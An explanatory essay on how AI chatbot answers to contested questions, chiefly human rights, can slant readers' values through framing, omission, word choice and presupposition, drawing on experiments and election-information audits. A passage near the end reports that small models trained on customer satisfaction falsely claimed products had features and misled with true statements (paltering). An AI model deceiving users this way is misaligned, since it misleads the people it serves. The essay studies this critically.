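# How AI answers to contested social questions influence readers' values

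## Contested questions, framing and slant

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about values as well as facts. Suppose someone types "How important are human rights?" and gets a few fluent paragraphs in reply. They start with the dignity of every person, then cover the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, and the rights to free speech, free belief and a fair trial. They end by calling rights the foundation of a just society, with half a sentence near the end mentioning that some governments see things differently. The dates and treaty quotations are all correct, but the reader has been given one position on a disputed matter as if it were background knowledge. An equally accurate reply could have started from social order or duties to family and left a different impression.

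Researchers in communication, political psychology and computer science study whether replies of this kind move people's values, and by how much.

### One question, several disputes

A normative question is about what is good, right or important rather than what is the case. "Is torture ever justified?" is a normative question, while "How many states have banned torture?" is a factual one. Many normative questions have an answer that almost everyone accepts. Hardly anybody now defends slavery, for example. A question is contested when informed people disagree about it and each position has a serious defence.

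Jones (2017), in *Human rights*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that the general idea of human rights is widely accepted today. Jones adds that even its champions face hard questions about what the rights contain, whether they should always take priority over competing considerations, and how far to reconcile them with cultural differences. A person who asks how important human rights are is therefore asking at least three things: whether rights are universal, which rights count, and what may override them.

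Formal agreement that human rights are universal is broad. Three quarters of the world's countries have ratified the major human rights treaties, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* entry, though ratifying a treaty does not guarantee compliance. Objections date back at least to 1947, when the board of the American Anthropological Association warned that the draft Universal Declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America. In the 1990s Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew and others argued that United Nations documents neglected "Asian values" such as family, social harmony and respect for leaders. They wanted to keep human rights but give less weight to some of them, chiefly the fundamental freedoms and the right to take part in democratic politics. Western representatives tended to hear this as an excuse for repression. In 1993 a world conference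 in Vienna responded by declaring that all human rights are "universal, indivisible and interdependent and interrelated". People can also agree on a list of rights without agreeing on the reasons for it. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain said in the 1940s that "we agree about the rights but on condition no one asks us why".

People also disagree about which rights count as human rights. Civil and political rights, such as free expression and protection from arbitrary arrest, are the least controversial. Economic and social rights, such as those to food, schooling and health care, are much more contested, and the United Nations put them in a separate treaty, under which states are to realise them progressively as resources allow. The philosopher Maurice Cranston objected that such rights concern matters like paid holidays, which are of no deep and universal interest. Other critics call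 them too expensive. Defenders reply that food and basic education are hardly luxuries, and that protecting liberty also costs money because it requires police and courts. Some critics on the left complain that these rights promise only a minimum and do too little for equality. Public support for a particular right can be solid but well short of unanimous. In Ipsos' international survey *Global Attitudes Towards Refugees* (2026), 66% agreed that people should be able to take refuge in another country from war or persecution.

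Few people treat most rights as absolute. After a hurricane, for example, the authorities may close roads and keep people out, and hardly anyone calls that an abuse. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend most rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but it exempts some, including the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, and freedom of thought and religion. Ipsos' *Global attitudes to human rights* (2019), a survey of about 17,000 people in 24 countries, found that 38% thought their country should never break international human rights law, 21% would allow it in extreme circumstances, and 22% considered the law only one factor to take into account.

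Agreement is very strong on torture and slavery and much weaker on housing or emergency powers. A writer who answers the whole question in one confident tone makes the disputed parts sound as certain as the agreed parts.

### Stance and slant

A stance is the position a text or person takes on a question. "Economic rights matter as much as civil ones" expresses a stance, which readers can see and dispute. Slant is a text's tendency to favour one side, whether or not it states a stance. For example, a reply can give one side four paragraphs and the other a clause, then end with "reasonable people disagree". In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) point out that a reply can acknowledge both sides and be factually correct while still favouring one through the space it gives each argument, the order of the arguments, or how confidently it words them. They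 note that earlier evaluations mostly recorded which viewpoints a model expressed and did not measure how much it emphasised each one.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 144 invented situations in which a government restricts a right, each in eight languages. They scored every response from 1 (strong rejection of the restriction) to 5 (strong endorsement). The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones. That amounts to a stance on which rights weigh more, and it follows the lines of the older philosophical dispute over these two groups of rights. The scores cannot show whether the same models would slant a general essay about human rights in the same direction.

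The source of a slant also matters. Latent slant appears in a model's default answers, while prompted slant comes from an instruction by a user, a developer, or an operator (a business that builds its own service on the model). Samway and colleagues produced prompted slant by telling the model before some tests that it was a staunch defender of individual rights, and before others that it was a staunch defender of government authority. Its endorsement of restrictions shifted considerably.

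Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, use a similar pair of terms but define them slightly differently. In their usage, "prompting bias" comes from users, and "latent bias" can include leanings that developers introduced deliberately. The difference matters when comparing results, because a reader who sees only the finished answer usually cannot tell whether the slant came from training, came from a hidden instruction by the company, or was unintended.

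### Framing

An accurate text can still be slanted through what is usually called framing. The most influential definition comes from Entman (1993), whose article *Framing* tried to bring together scattered uses of the word across the social sciences. To frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that promotes a particular view of the matter. Salience means how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience. A writer can make a point more salient by placing it early, repeating it, or tying it to a familiar symbol.

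According to Entman, frames typically do up to four things: define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. In his example, American news coverage during the cold war treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side. A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents, because readers seldom think of the missing alternatives themselves.

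Equivalence framing, one of two kinds of framing that researchers distinguish, describes the same facts in logically equivalent words. In the classic demonstration, which Entman retells, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With that wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the certain option was worded as "400 people will die", the same outcome, only 22% chose it.

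Emphasis framing stresses some true considerations over others that are also true. Otieno, Spada and Renkl (2013), in *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning*, cite a study that presented a planned Ku Klux Klan rally to some people as a matter of free speech and to others as a threat to public order. Both descriptions can be true of the same rally, but they give readers different information, which makes the results hard to interpret. If readers of the free-speech version turn out more tolerant, the cause may be the emphasis, or they may have learned of a consideration the other readers never saw.

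A long chatbot answer to a question of value has far more room for emphasis framing than for equivalence framing, because the model has to select a handful of considerations from dozens. In *Framing social policy preferences*, a review of 167 studies, Laenen (2026) counts any emphasis that may influence people's preferences as framing, whether or not it is deliberate. Laenen also concludes that framing effects are not inherently strong or weak, but depend on the frame, the sender, the receiver and the context. Finding a frame in a text therefore does not show that it influenced anyone.

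### How researchers measure a change of opinion

Finding out whether AI answers influence readers' values requires studying the readers. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign texts to readers at random. With enough people, the groups then resemble each other in everything except the text, so a difference in their later opinions that is too large to be due to chance must come from what they read. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who do not is less reliable, because the two groups already differ in age, education and politics.

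Shu and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two historical events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the first departments of Ethnic Studies. They randomly assigned each participant to read summaries from Wikipedia (the comparison group), from the model GPT-4o with no political instruction, or from GPT-4o instructed to write from a liberal or a conservative perspective. After each summary, participants answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Psychologists call this kind of overall evaluation of an issue an attitude.

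Readers of the uninstructed GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57 and readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47. A gap of 0.1 points means little until one knows how much people differ anyway. The usual measure of that spread is the standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance between an individual answer and the average. Dividing the gap by the spread gives the SD effect, also known as Cohen's *d*. The published figures imply a spread of about 0.7, so:

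(3.57 − 3.47) / 0.7 = 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 0.14

The two groups differ by about one seventh of the ordinary spread of opinion. This measure does not depend on the scale a study used, so readers can compare it across studies. On a scale from 0 to 100 where answers spread by 25 points, the same effect would be a shift of about 3.5 points.

An effect size of 0.14 is small by the usual rule of thumb, which counts 0.2 as small. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average reader of the GPT-4o summaries would be at about the 56th percentile of the Wikipedia readers, compared with the 50th if there were no effect. The same average could result from one reader in ten shifting by a whole point or from every reader shifting slightly.

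The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Assuming the four groups were about equal, with some 480 people in each, a rough calculation puts the plausible range for the gap at about 0.01 to 0.19 points. Participants gave their opinions straight after reading, so the estimate covers only the immediate effect.

Shu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, so they measured a difference between two sources, and Wikipedia may have a slant of its own. Otieno and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of framing in an experiment with 91 students, who all read the same core article about the Asian ladybug, an invasive insect. Only the headline and the opening and closing paragraphs varied, with one neutral version and three emotional or personal ones. Students who read the emotional and personal versions saw more risk in the ladybug and reported stronger negative emotions.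 However, the sample was small, and few people held a view on the subject beforehand.

### Why chatbots raise the question anew

Newspapers, textbooks and teachers have always framed contested questions, but there are many of them and their slants partly offset one another. A single chatbot answers an enormous number of people, and if its default answers lean, they may lean the same way in every conversation. A shift of a tenth of a point is trivial for one reader, but across a large public it could change which side of a close question has the majority.

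The same lean can also enter what people write to each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a 2026 conference paper, presents evidence that models from several popular families add a directional bias when people ask them to draft or improve texts on political topics. It also examines how that bias could affect the opinions of whole populations. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history experiment, called its effects "modest" in a press release, AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, and suggested that they could compound in people who consult chatbots often. That is a reasonable conjecture, but the experiment cannot test it because each person read only two short summaries.

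Readers of a party newspaper know whose view they are getting and can discount it accordingly. Even an ordinary news report usually identifies the reporter and the newspaper, so readers know whom to be suspicious of. A chatbot's answer has no byline, and developers aim for an impartial manner. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, quoted by learntechmaury in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, says the company wants Claude to be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political ...". Even a model that deserved this reputation might still slant its readers' views. Entman observed that reporters can follow every rule of objective reporting and still pass on a dominant frame that keeps most of their audience from making a balanced assessment.

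## How an accurate answer can favour one side

The two answers below to "How important are human rights?" are constructed examples, not the output of any model. Each has 82 words, mentions both sides and gets its dates and events right, but they leave opposite impressions.

Constructed example that stresses protection from abuse (the "protection answer"):

> Human rights protect people from abuse by those in power. In 1948, after the Holocaust, the United Nations recognised that everyone has equal rights from birth, and not one country voted no. Torture victims and jailed dissidents have relied on those rights ever since. Some regimes claim that human rights are a Western idea that undermines their sovereignty, but anti-colonial movements invoked the same rights against Western empires. Without such rights, people have little defence when their own government turns on them.

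Constructed example that stresses duties, sovereignty and cultural difference (the "duties answer"):

> Societies rest on duties as well as rights. In 1947 American anthropologists warned that a universal declaration of human rights might express only Western values, and eight countries abstained when the United Nations adopted one a year later. In the 1990s Asian leaders pointed out that freedom depends on social order. Supporters claim that human rights restrain cruel governments, but research shows that many states sign the treaties without changing their conduct. A sovereign nation has to balance rights against its own traditions and needs.

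In December 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. An AI could accurately answer that no country voted against it, or that eight countries abstained. A reader could easily infer international agreement from the first answer and division from the second.

### Choosing and arranging the arguments

Even a long answer has to leave out some arguments. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan compared models' answers with lists of the main arguments on 28 topics. With room for 1,000 words, no model's answers included more than 58.4% of those arguments on average. An omission therefore proves little by itself, and the test is whether the omissions favour one side.

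Each of the two sample answers favours one side by what it leaves out. The protection answer omits the abstentions and the poor record of treaty compliance. The duties answer omits the Holocaust, which largely explains why governments wanted a declaration, and Article 29 of the Declaration, which says that everyone has duties to the community. Someone who reads only the duties answer could easily conclude that the Declaration ignores duties, although the answer never says so.

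Models sometimes drop material without being told to. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, had language models rewrite political news articles for an experiment with readers. The models removed quotations from some of the articles, which was not part of the experimental design. Losing a quotation need not make an article false, but readers no longer get the speaker's view in the speaker's own words.

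The opening of an answer gives the reader a standard for judging what follows, so reversing the sentences of either sample could change its effect while leaving every fact the same. When an answer opens with abuse by those in power, a later appeal to sovereignty looks like an excuse for abuse. When it opens with duties, rights look like one commitment among several, and a government that limits them seems to be doing its ordinary job. Position is only a rough clue to slant, though, because an answer can open with an argument and then develop it only briefly or reject it, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan point out.

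The space given to each side is easier to count. In the protection answer, the objection about Western ideas and sovereignty takes up 14 of the 82 words. In the duties answer, the case for human rights as a restraint on governments takes up eight words. Both answers cover both sides, and the short passages would be no truer if they were longer. But the extra words give the favoured side dates, people and reasons, while the answer only asserts the other side's view, so a reader has little means of defending it.

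Both samples also follow the few words for the other side with an immediate reply, in a sentence of the form "some people claim this, but that". Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan treat this separately from how much space each side gets, and distinguish arguments an answer asserts from arguments it mentions only to counter. They print one example by the model Grok 4, written under a 200-word limit, which raises arguments for and against an abolition and dismisses those in favour.

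The order of the clauses affects which side the sentence favours. The protection answer could have read: "Anti-colonial movements invoked human rights against Western empires, but some governments regard them as a Western idea that undermines their sovereignty." This version states the same two facts but gives the sceptics the last word. The original rebuttals are also weaker than they sound. The fact that colonised peoples invoked human rights shows that the idea appealed to people outside the West, but not that it leaves governments enough freedom to run their own affairs. Likewise, the fact that many states sign treaties and ignore them does not show that rights never restrain anyone. The word "but" encourages the reader to treat each objection as answered.

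### Wording

Wikipedia's edit history is unusually good evidence of how single words can favour one side. Wikipedia asks its editors to write from a "neutral point of view" and keeps every earlier version of each article, so researchers can see what editors changed when they thought a sentence was biased. In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky collected thousands of these changes and classified a sample of 100. In 57, the problem was a loaded word, usually a term associated with one side of a dispute. In the other 43, it was how certain or doubtful a statement sounded.

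In a sentence about Israeli forces and the eastern half of Jerusalem, an editor replaced "liberated" with "captured". Both verbs describe the same military event, but "liberated" also implies that the territory had been wrongly held. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of research on media bias, calls it "connotation bias" when different words for the same thing carry different associations.

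The samples do the same with governments. "Regimes" in the protection answer and "a sovereign nation" in the duties answer could refer to the same country. A reader may naturally suspect a regime's motives but think a sovereign nation should make its own decisions. Neither term commits the writer to a claim that a reader could check.

Political parties choose their vocabulary to favour their side. According to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), American Republicans say "death tax" and "gun control" where Democrats say "estate tax" and "gun safety". Both tax names refer to the same tax, but "death tax" makes it sound like a charge for dying, which could fall on anyone, while "estate tax" brings to mind people with estates.

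Presupposition depends more on grammar than on vocabulary. A sentence presupposes something when it takes it for granted instead of stating it. This usually happens with what linguists call factive verbs, such as "know" and "realise". *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), a paper on how language models handle expressions of certainty, gives the example "He realizes Madrid is the capital of France", which sounds wrong because people can only realise something true. A presupposition also remains when the sentence is negative, so "She didn't realise that the shop was closed" still implies that it was closed.

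The word "recognised" favours one side in the protection answer. Saying that the United Nations *recognised* in 1948 that everyone has equal rights from birth implies that people already had those rights. Many philosophers hold that view, while others think that rights exist only once laws or institutions create them. "Declared" would have described the same event without taking a side. In the duties answer, "pointed out" similarly implies that Lee Kuan Yew was right that freedom depends on social order. His view is serious but disputed, and "argued" would have left the matter open.

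Presupposition is a borderline case of a slanted answer being true in every sentence. Someone who rejects the presupposed claim could fairly say the sentence is not quite true. But the date, the vote and the speakers are all correct, and those are the parts a reader is likely to question.

Writers can also tilt a text by hedging one side more than the other. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) lists words that news writers use to affirm a statement, such as "show", "reveal" and "confirm", and words that cast doubt on one, such as "claim", "allege" and "so-called". The duties answer uses one of each: supporters *claim* that human rights restrain cruel governments, but research *shows* that many states sign treaties without changing their conduct. Political scientists have studied both questions, and some have found that treaties improve conduct in certain countries, so the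 answer could have put "research shows" before a version of either statement.

An answer presents a view most confidently when it states the view without attributing it to anyone. "Human rights protect people from abuse by those in power" has no source or qualification, so it reads as common knowledge. The same answer attributes the opposing view to "some regimes", which only "claim" it. This attribution is accurate, since some governments do make that argument, but the answer is unbalanced because it attributes only one side's view. If it had begun "Supporters claim that human rights protect people from abuse", it would have treated both views the same way.

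### Examples, sources and the last sentence

The protection answer mentions the Holocaust, torture victims and jailed dissidents. These are fair examples, and they come from the part of the subject where people agree most. A reader who has just thought about torture will find it hard to disagree that human rights are vital, and may extend that conviction to rights that are much more disputed, such as a right to housing. The same answer would be far less stirring if its main example were paid holidays.

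The duties answer favours one side through its choice of sources. The anthropologists' warning is persuasive because it came from American scholars, who had no obvious reason to attack Western values. The answer omits the American Anthropological Association's 1999 declaration supporting human rights. "Asian leaders" is also a very broad description of a few politicians. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, publicly rejected Lee's argument in 1994 and argued that Asia had its own democratic traditions. Including Kim would have made it much harder to read the dispute as one between Asia and the West.

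Finally, each sample ends with a judgement. The protection answer closes with people who have little defence against their own government, and the duties answer with a nation that has to balance rights against its traditions. Neither sentence adds information, but each gives the reader a conclusion to draw from the facts before it. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan would label such an ending "editorial", their term for a sentence that commits to a position, even if it partly restates earlier arguments. If the two samples swapped their last sentences, each conclusion would seem surprising, because the rest of the answer prepares the reader for the original one.

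### When no neutral word exists

Much of this is easy to correct. A writer can replace "regimes" with "governments" and "recognised" with "declared" without losing anything. In some disputes, however, every available word favours one side or another.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to questions that differ only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They note that these terms are not always strictly equivalent, because each label can describe the people concerned differently. Such pairs differ from equivalence framing, since there is no plain wording that both "undocumented" and "illegal" restate.

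The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency whose style guide many newspapers follow, tried to avoid this problem when it revised its advice on immigration terms in 2013. *‘Illegal immigrant’ no more*, by Paul Colford, gives the reasoning of AP's executive editor, Kathleen Carroll. The agency had already rejected "undocumented" as imprecise, since a person may have many documents but lack the ones needed for legal residence. It then dropped "illegal immigrant" because "illegal" should describe an action, not a person. Reporters could still write that someone was living in a country illegally. A 2026 commentary, Observer Today's *words matter in coverage of the news*, indicates that the advice still stands.

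Reporters mostly dropped the banned label without describing the action instead. According to the American Economic Association, the economist Milena Djourelova examined AP's immigration coverage from 2009 to 2017 and found that the label almost vanished, largely because direct references to legal status did too. The amount of coverage and its general tone did not change. Avoiding the loaded word in this way was an improvement for readers who consider legal status irrelevant to most stories, but readers who consider it important lost a fact.

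The Associated Press's ban on the term "illegal immigrant" seems to have affected opinion slightly. *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2023) compared places whose local media relied more and less on AP, before and after the ban. A one-standard-deviation increase in reliance on AP was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in support for more border security, about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Views on health care and gay marriage did not change, which makes it less likely that these places were simply becoming more liberal. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of removing the label from the effect of removing the information it conveyed.

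Choosing a term for the cutting or removal of parts of girls' genitals for non-medical reasons is even harder. UNFPA's *Female genital mutilation (FGM) frequently asked questions* (2024), a guide by the United Nations agency for reproductive health, traces the history of three terms. "Female circumcision" came first, and critics objected that it suggested a parallel with male circumcision and obscured the harm. "Female genital mutilation" gained support in the late 1970s because it stresses how grave the act is and marks it as a violation of rights. "Female genital cutting" appeared in the late 1990s, partly out of concern that "mutilation" demeans the communities involved and implies that parents act out of malice. Some organisations now combine the last two terms as "FGM/C".

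UNFPA has changed its position on whether to say female genital "cutting" or "mutilation". On a page archived in 2005, it used "cutting" and called it "the more neutral term". It now prefers "mutilation", which it says reflects its human rights perspective. EndVAWnow's *Use of term female genital mutilation*, guidance for people who work against violence towards women, rejects "cutting" outright because it plays down the pain and the damage to health. On that view, using the milder word is a concession to defenders of the practice.

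The bioethicist Brian Earp also opposes the practice when a person cannot consent, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about the word. In *Mutilation or enhancement*, he reports conversations with women who consider themselves circumcised, not mutilated, and who find it stigmatising when others define their bodies for them, so he writes "medically unnecessary genital cutting" for all sexes. This term is accurate, but it groups the female practice with male circumcision, a comparison UNFPA wants to avoid. The European Union's gender equality agency, EIGE, cites a joint statement by United Nations bodies that mentions some evidence that "mutilation" was estranging practising communities and perhaps slowing change. People who agree that the practice should end can therefore disagree about whether the word is accurate, respectful or effective.

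Giving both names is a common compromise, but one name still has to come first. *Are They Following the Guidelines or Not?* (Crowe, 2026) relays a complaint about Apple's and Google's maps, which show some disputed waters with a second name in brackets, as in "Persian Gulf (Arabian Gulf)" and "Sea of Japan (East Sea)". The companies justify using "Gulf of America" by citing official guidelines against such brackets, so whether a place gets a second name is also a choice. A model can explain in a sentence or two who uses which term and why, but it still has to use some term in the rest of the answer.

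### Confidence that is not slant

These devices do not always indicate slant. "Research shows" is the right phrase when research does show something, and a view that hardly anyone defends does not need half the space. Recasens and colleagues note that factive verbs such as "realised" and "revealed" are biased when only one side accepts the statement that follows, but not when reliable sources accept it. They add that writers can also introduce bias by casting doubt on something commonly accepted as true. Wikipedia's style guide likewise warns editors against presenting contested opinions as facts or uncontroversial facts as mere opinions.

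The right answer to both "Was the Holocaust real?" and "Is slavery wrong?" is a plain yes. Adding "although some disagree" would be literally accurate, but it would mislead readers about how strong the evidence for the Holocaust is or how widely people agree that slavery is wrong.

In *Do LLMs exhibit demographic parity in responses to queries about Human Rights?*, Javed, Kay and colleagues (2025) looked for unwarranted doubt of this kind. They took 15 questions based on the Universal Declaration, such as whether a group should have the right to be free from slavery or to a fair hearing, and asked each about 17 national and ethnic groups. They counted an answer as hedged if it mentioned an opposing view, even briefly. The three models they tested, all from 2024, hedged in 8% to 19% of cases. The researchers accept that hedging can be desirable where several views are justifiable, but argue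 that the Declaration settles these questions.

That argument is very strong for slavery and weaker for some other items on the list. One answer they classify as hedged affirms the right to seek asylum from persecution, then mentions public debate about security and about how many people a country can take in. That debate is real, and a reader could reasonably want to know about it. But the question was whether people may *seek* asylum, not how many a country should admit, so the extra material changes the subject and weakens the yes.

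Their comparison between groups avoids this difficulty because the right in question stays the same. All three models hedged less than their own average about Japanese people, Ukrainians and Ghanaians, among others, and more than average about some other groups. If a model plainly affirms a right for one nationality but adds doubts for another, its answers are slanted against the second, whatever one thinks of the right itself.

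## Why checking the facts does not reveal a slant

Muse Spark, the model behind Meta's chatbot, twice gave November 4 as the date of the 2026 US midterm elections (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). A voter can pick out that date, look it up on the state's election website, find that the election is on November 3, and ignore the chatbot. The check takes a minute and works even for someone who knew nothing about the election beforehand.

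Readers can catch a factual error by finding a source that contradicts a specific claim. A slanted answer about the importance of human rights may contain no false claims, and readers can't look up how much weight each consideration should have had.

### Questions with an answer key

In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, asked six chatbots about voting in ten American states. Before scoring the replies to ordinary voter questions, they wrote a full answer to each question from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes in the law, so that they could score omissions as well as mistakes. They classed an answer as incomplete if its core was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. Of the English answers, 16% were incomplete or unclear,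 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate.

A larger test in October 2026 covered seven chatbots and AI search tools. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives the results for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In a sample of answers on voting logistics, 13.9% contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, as was one in ten of ChatGPT's.

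Omissions are easy to score in answers about how to vote because almost everyone who asks wants their ballot to count. That aim determines which details are essential, and the state's election office can confirm them.

The June test also included leading questions built on false or misleading claims, such as claims about voting machines. Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging replies to 22% of these questions and Gemini to 18%. Hedging is a fault here because the public record settles these questions.

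### Questions without one

A careful reader who looked up the dates, events and speakers in the previous section's answer about duties would find no mistakes, and might well trust the answer more afterwards. But the answer ends with the claim that a sovereign nation *has* to balance rights against its traditions and needs, which the reader can't check against any record.

Omissions are harder to notice. Only a reader who already knows Article 29 of the Universal Declaration will notice that the answer about duties leaves it out, and people who know the Declaration that well probably don't ask a chatbot how important human rights are. A reader could ask the model for the best opposing case, but would first need a reason to suspect that the reply had left it out.

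A reader who found every missing fact would still have to decide how much space each one deserves, such as how many words to give the Holocaust and how many to give national sovereignty. Two historians could agree on every fact in both sample answers and still disagree about which answer is fairer, because they differ on what matters. They can't settle that by checking a source, the way a call to the election office would settle a disagreement about a registration deadline.

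Researchers can still grade answers for bias, but their results depend on a standard that other people may reject. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. Anyone can check each factual error, but the 90% figure is much harder to interpret because it also depends on what the graders counted as bias and as a good source.

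### Measuring both faults in the same models

Researchers can check the tone of a summary against its source text, but they have no such reference for an essay on human rights. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, compared summaries with their sources and also tested the same models for factual errors. The summaries changed the sentiment of their source in 26.42% of cases. On questions about news from after their training data ended, the models presented false information as fact (hallucinated) 60.33% of the time.

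Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) explain the two measurements in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* For sentiment, a language model labelled each source text and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted the pairs whose labels differed. For errors, they took real news items, made a second version of each that stated the opposite, and asked the models whether each version was true.

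The sentiment test can find a fault in a summary that contains no false statements. For example, a summary can turn a lukewarm review into praise by leaving out two complaints, though everything it keeps may be true of the product. But the test is crude because it has only three labels. It counts a summary as unchanged if the summary keeps the overall tone but leaves out the most important objection, or if it faithfully summarizes a one-sided article.

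The two percentages come from different tasks, so they do not show that errors are more common than slant. The models were also mostly small, and the only closed one was the old GPT-3.5-turbo. Chatbots with web search can now check recent news, so the error rate is weak evidence of how often they get facts wrong. Search helps much less with tone, because no web page gives the right tone.

The researchers also tested whether the summaries affected decisions. UC San Diego's account of the experiment, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, describes 70 participants who read either original reviews or AI summaries for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The university reports this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, or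 about 62% in relative terms.

That is a very large effect, probably in large part because of the choice of examples. The researchers deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive. Such reversals occurred in only 1.4% to 2.2% of the review summaries from the four models covered by the earlier version of the paper. The most common change there was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make a product less attractive. The experiment is good evidence that a big change of tone can alter what people say they would buy. It does not establish how often an ordinary summary has this effect, and a result about buying a headset may not apply to moral convictions.

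### Misleading with true statements

Fact-checkers know that a true sentence can mislead, and many of them try to catch such sentences. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) defines misleading content as factually correct content with an implied meaning that is false or unsupported. In its example, a sentence says that John and Marilyn had a fight and broke up, which suggests that the fight led to the break-up. If John had already decided to leave, the sentence is true but misleading. A checker can catch this by stating the implied claim and checking it too.

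Paltering means misleading someone with true statements. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI assistant that tells a customer about an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. They studied how paltering changes when developers train a model on human ratings, a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

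Their main experiment took place in a simulated shop, where the customer could see only the prices and had to ask the assistant about everything else. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. After the training, the models made more false claims of a kind that a specification sheet would expose, though this was only part of what changed. For example, when a product lacked a desired feature, Llama 3 8B claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before the training and 67.9% of the time afterwards.

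Paltering also became more frequent after the training, and it did more damage each time. Liang and colleagues estimated how much worse the evaluators' purchases turned out when an answer contained each type of misleading language. On their scale, the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed at about 0.55, so paltering ended up the more harmful of the two. These were small models trained for a narrow goal, so the figures cannot be applied to the chatbots people use today, but they show that rewarding a model for pleasing people can make paltering worse.

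People also often disagree about whether a text is misleading, far more than they would about a spelling mistake or a wrong date. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, Liang and colleagues asked people to identify paltering (misleading with true statements) and three other kinds of misleading language in models' answers. Participants' agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

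The same researchers tested larger models from 2024 on political questions. When the prompt included a left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoint, the share of Llama 3.3 70B's answers that contained paltering rose from 0% to 19%. They also found "weasel words", vague phrases such as "it could be argued", in 36% to 83% of answers to questions of political opinion, depending on the model. This second result is hard to judge, because a phrase that avoids a commitment in a sales pitch may accurately describe the state of the debate in an answer about whether rights are universal.

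During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Chicago Tribune published a story that was true but misleading. Its headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and went on to mention an official investigation into the cause. More than 50 million Facebook users saw the story, over a fifth of the site's American users, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. It had more than six times as many views as all the content that fact-checkers had flagged.

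A fact-checker would have had to approve the headline because the doctor had died, the interval between the vaccination and the death was correct, and an investigation was under way. Many readers probably still concluded that the vaccine killed the doctor and could kill them. The headline left out the number they needed, which was how many people had taken the vaccine without such harm.

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much stories like this one affected readers' intentions to get vaccinated. They combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate the effects of 13,206 links. A link's total impact depends on how much it changes a reader's intention and on how many people see it. The flagged falsehoods were more persuasive per view than the misleading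 stories without a flag (MIT Sloan, 2024). But far fewer people saw them, and their total impact was 46 times smaller (Penn Engineering, *Reexamining Misinformation*). The best predictor of whether a story put people off vaccination was how strongly it implied that vaccines endanger health (VaccineNation, *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*).

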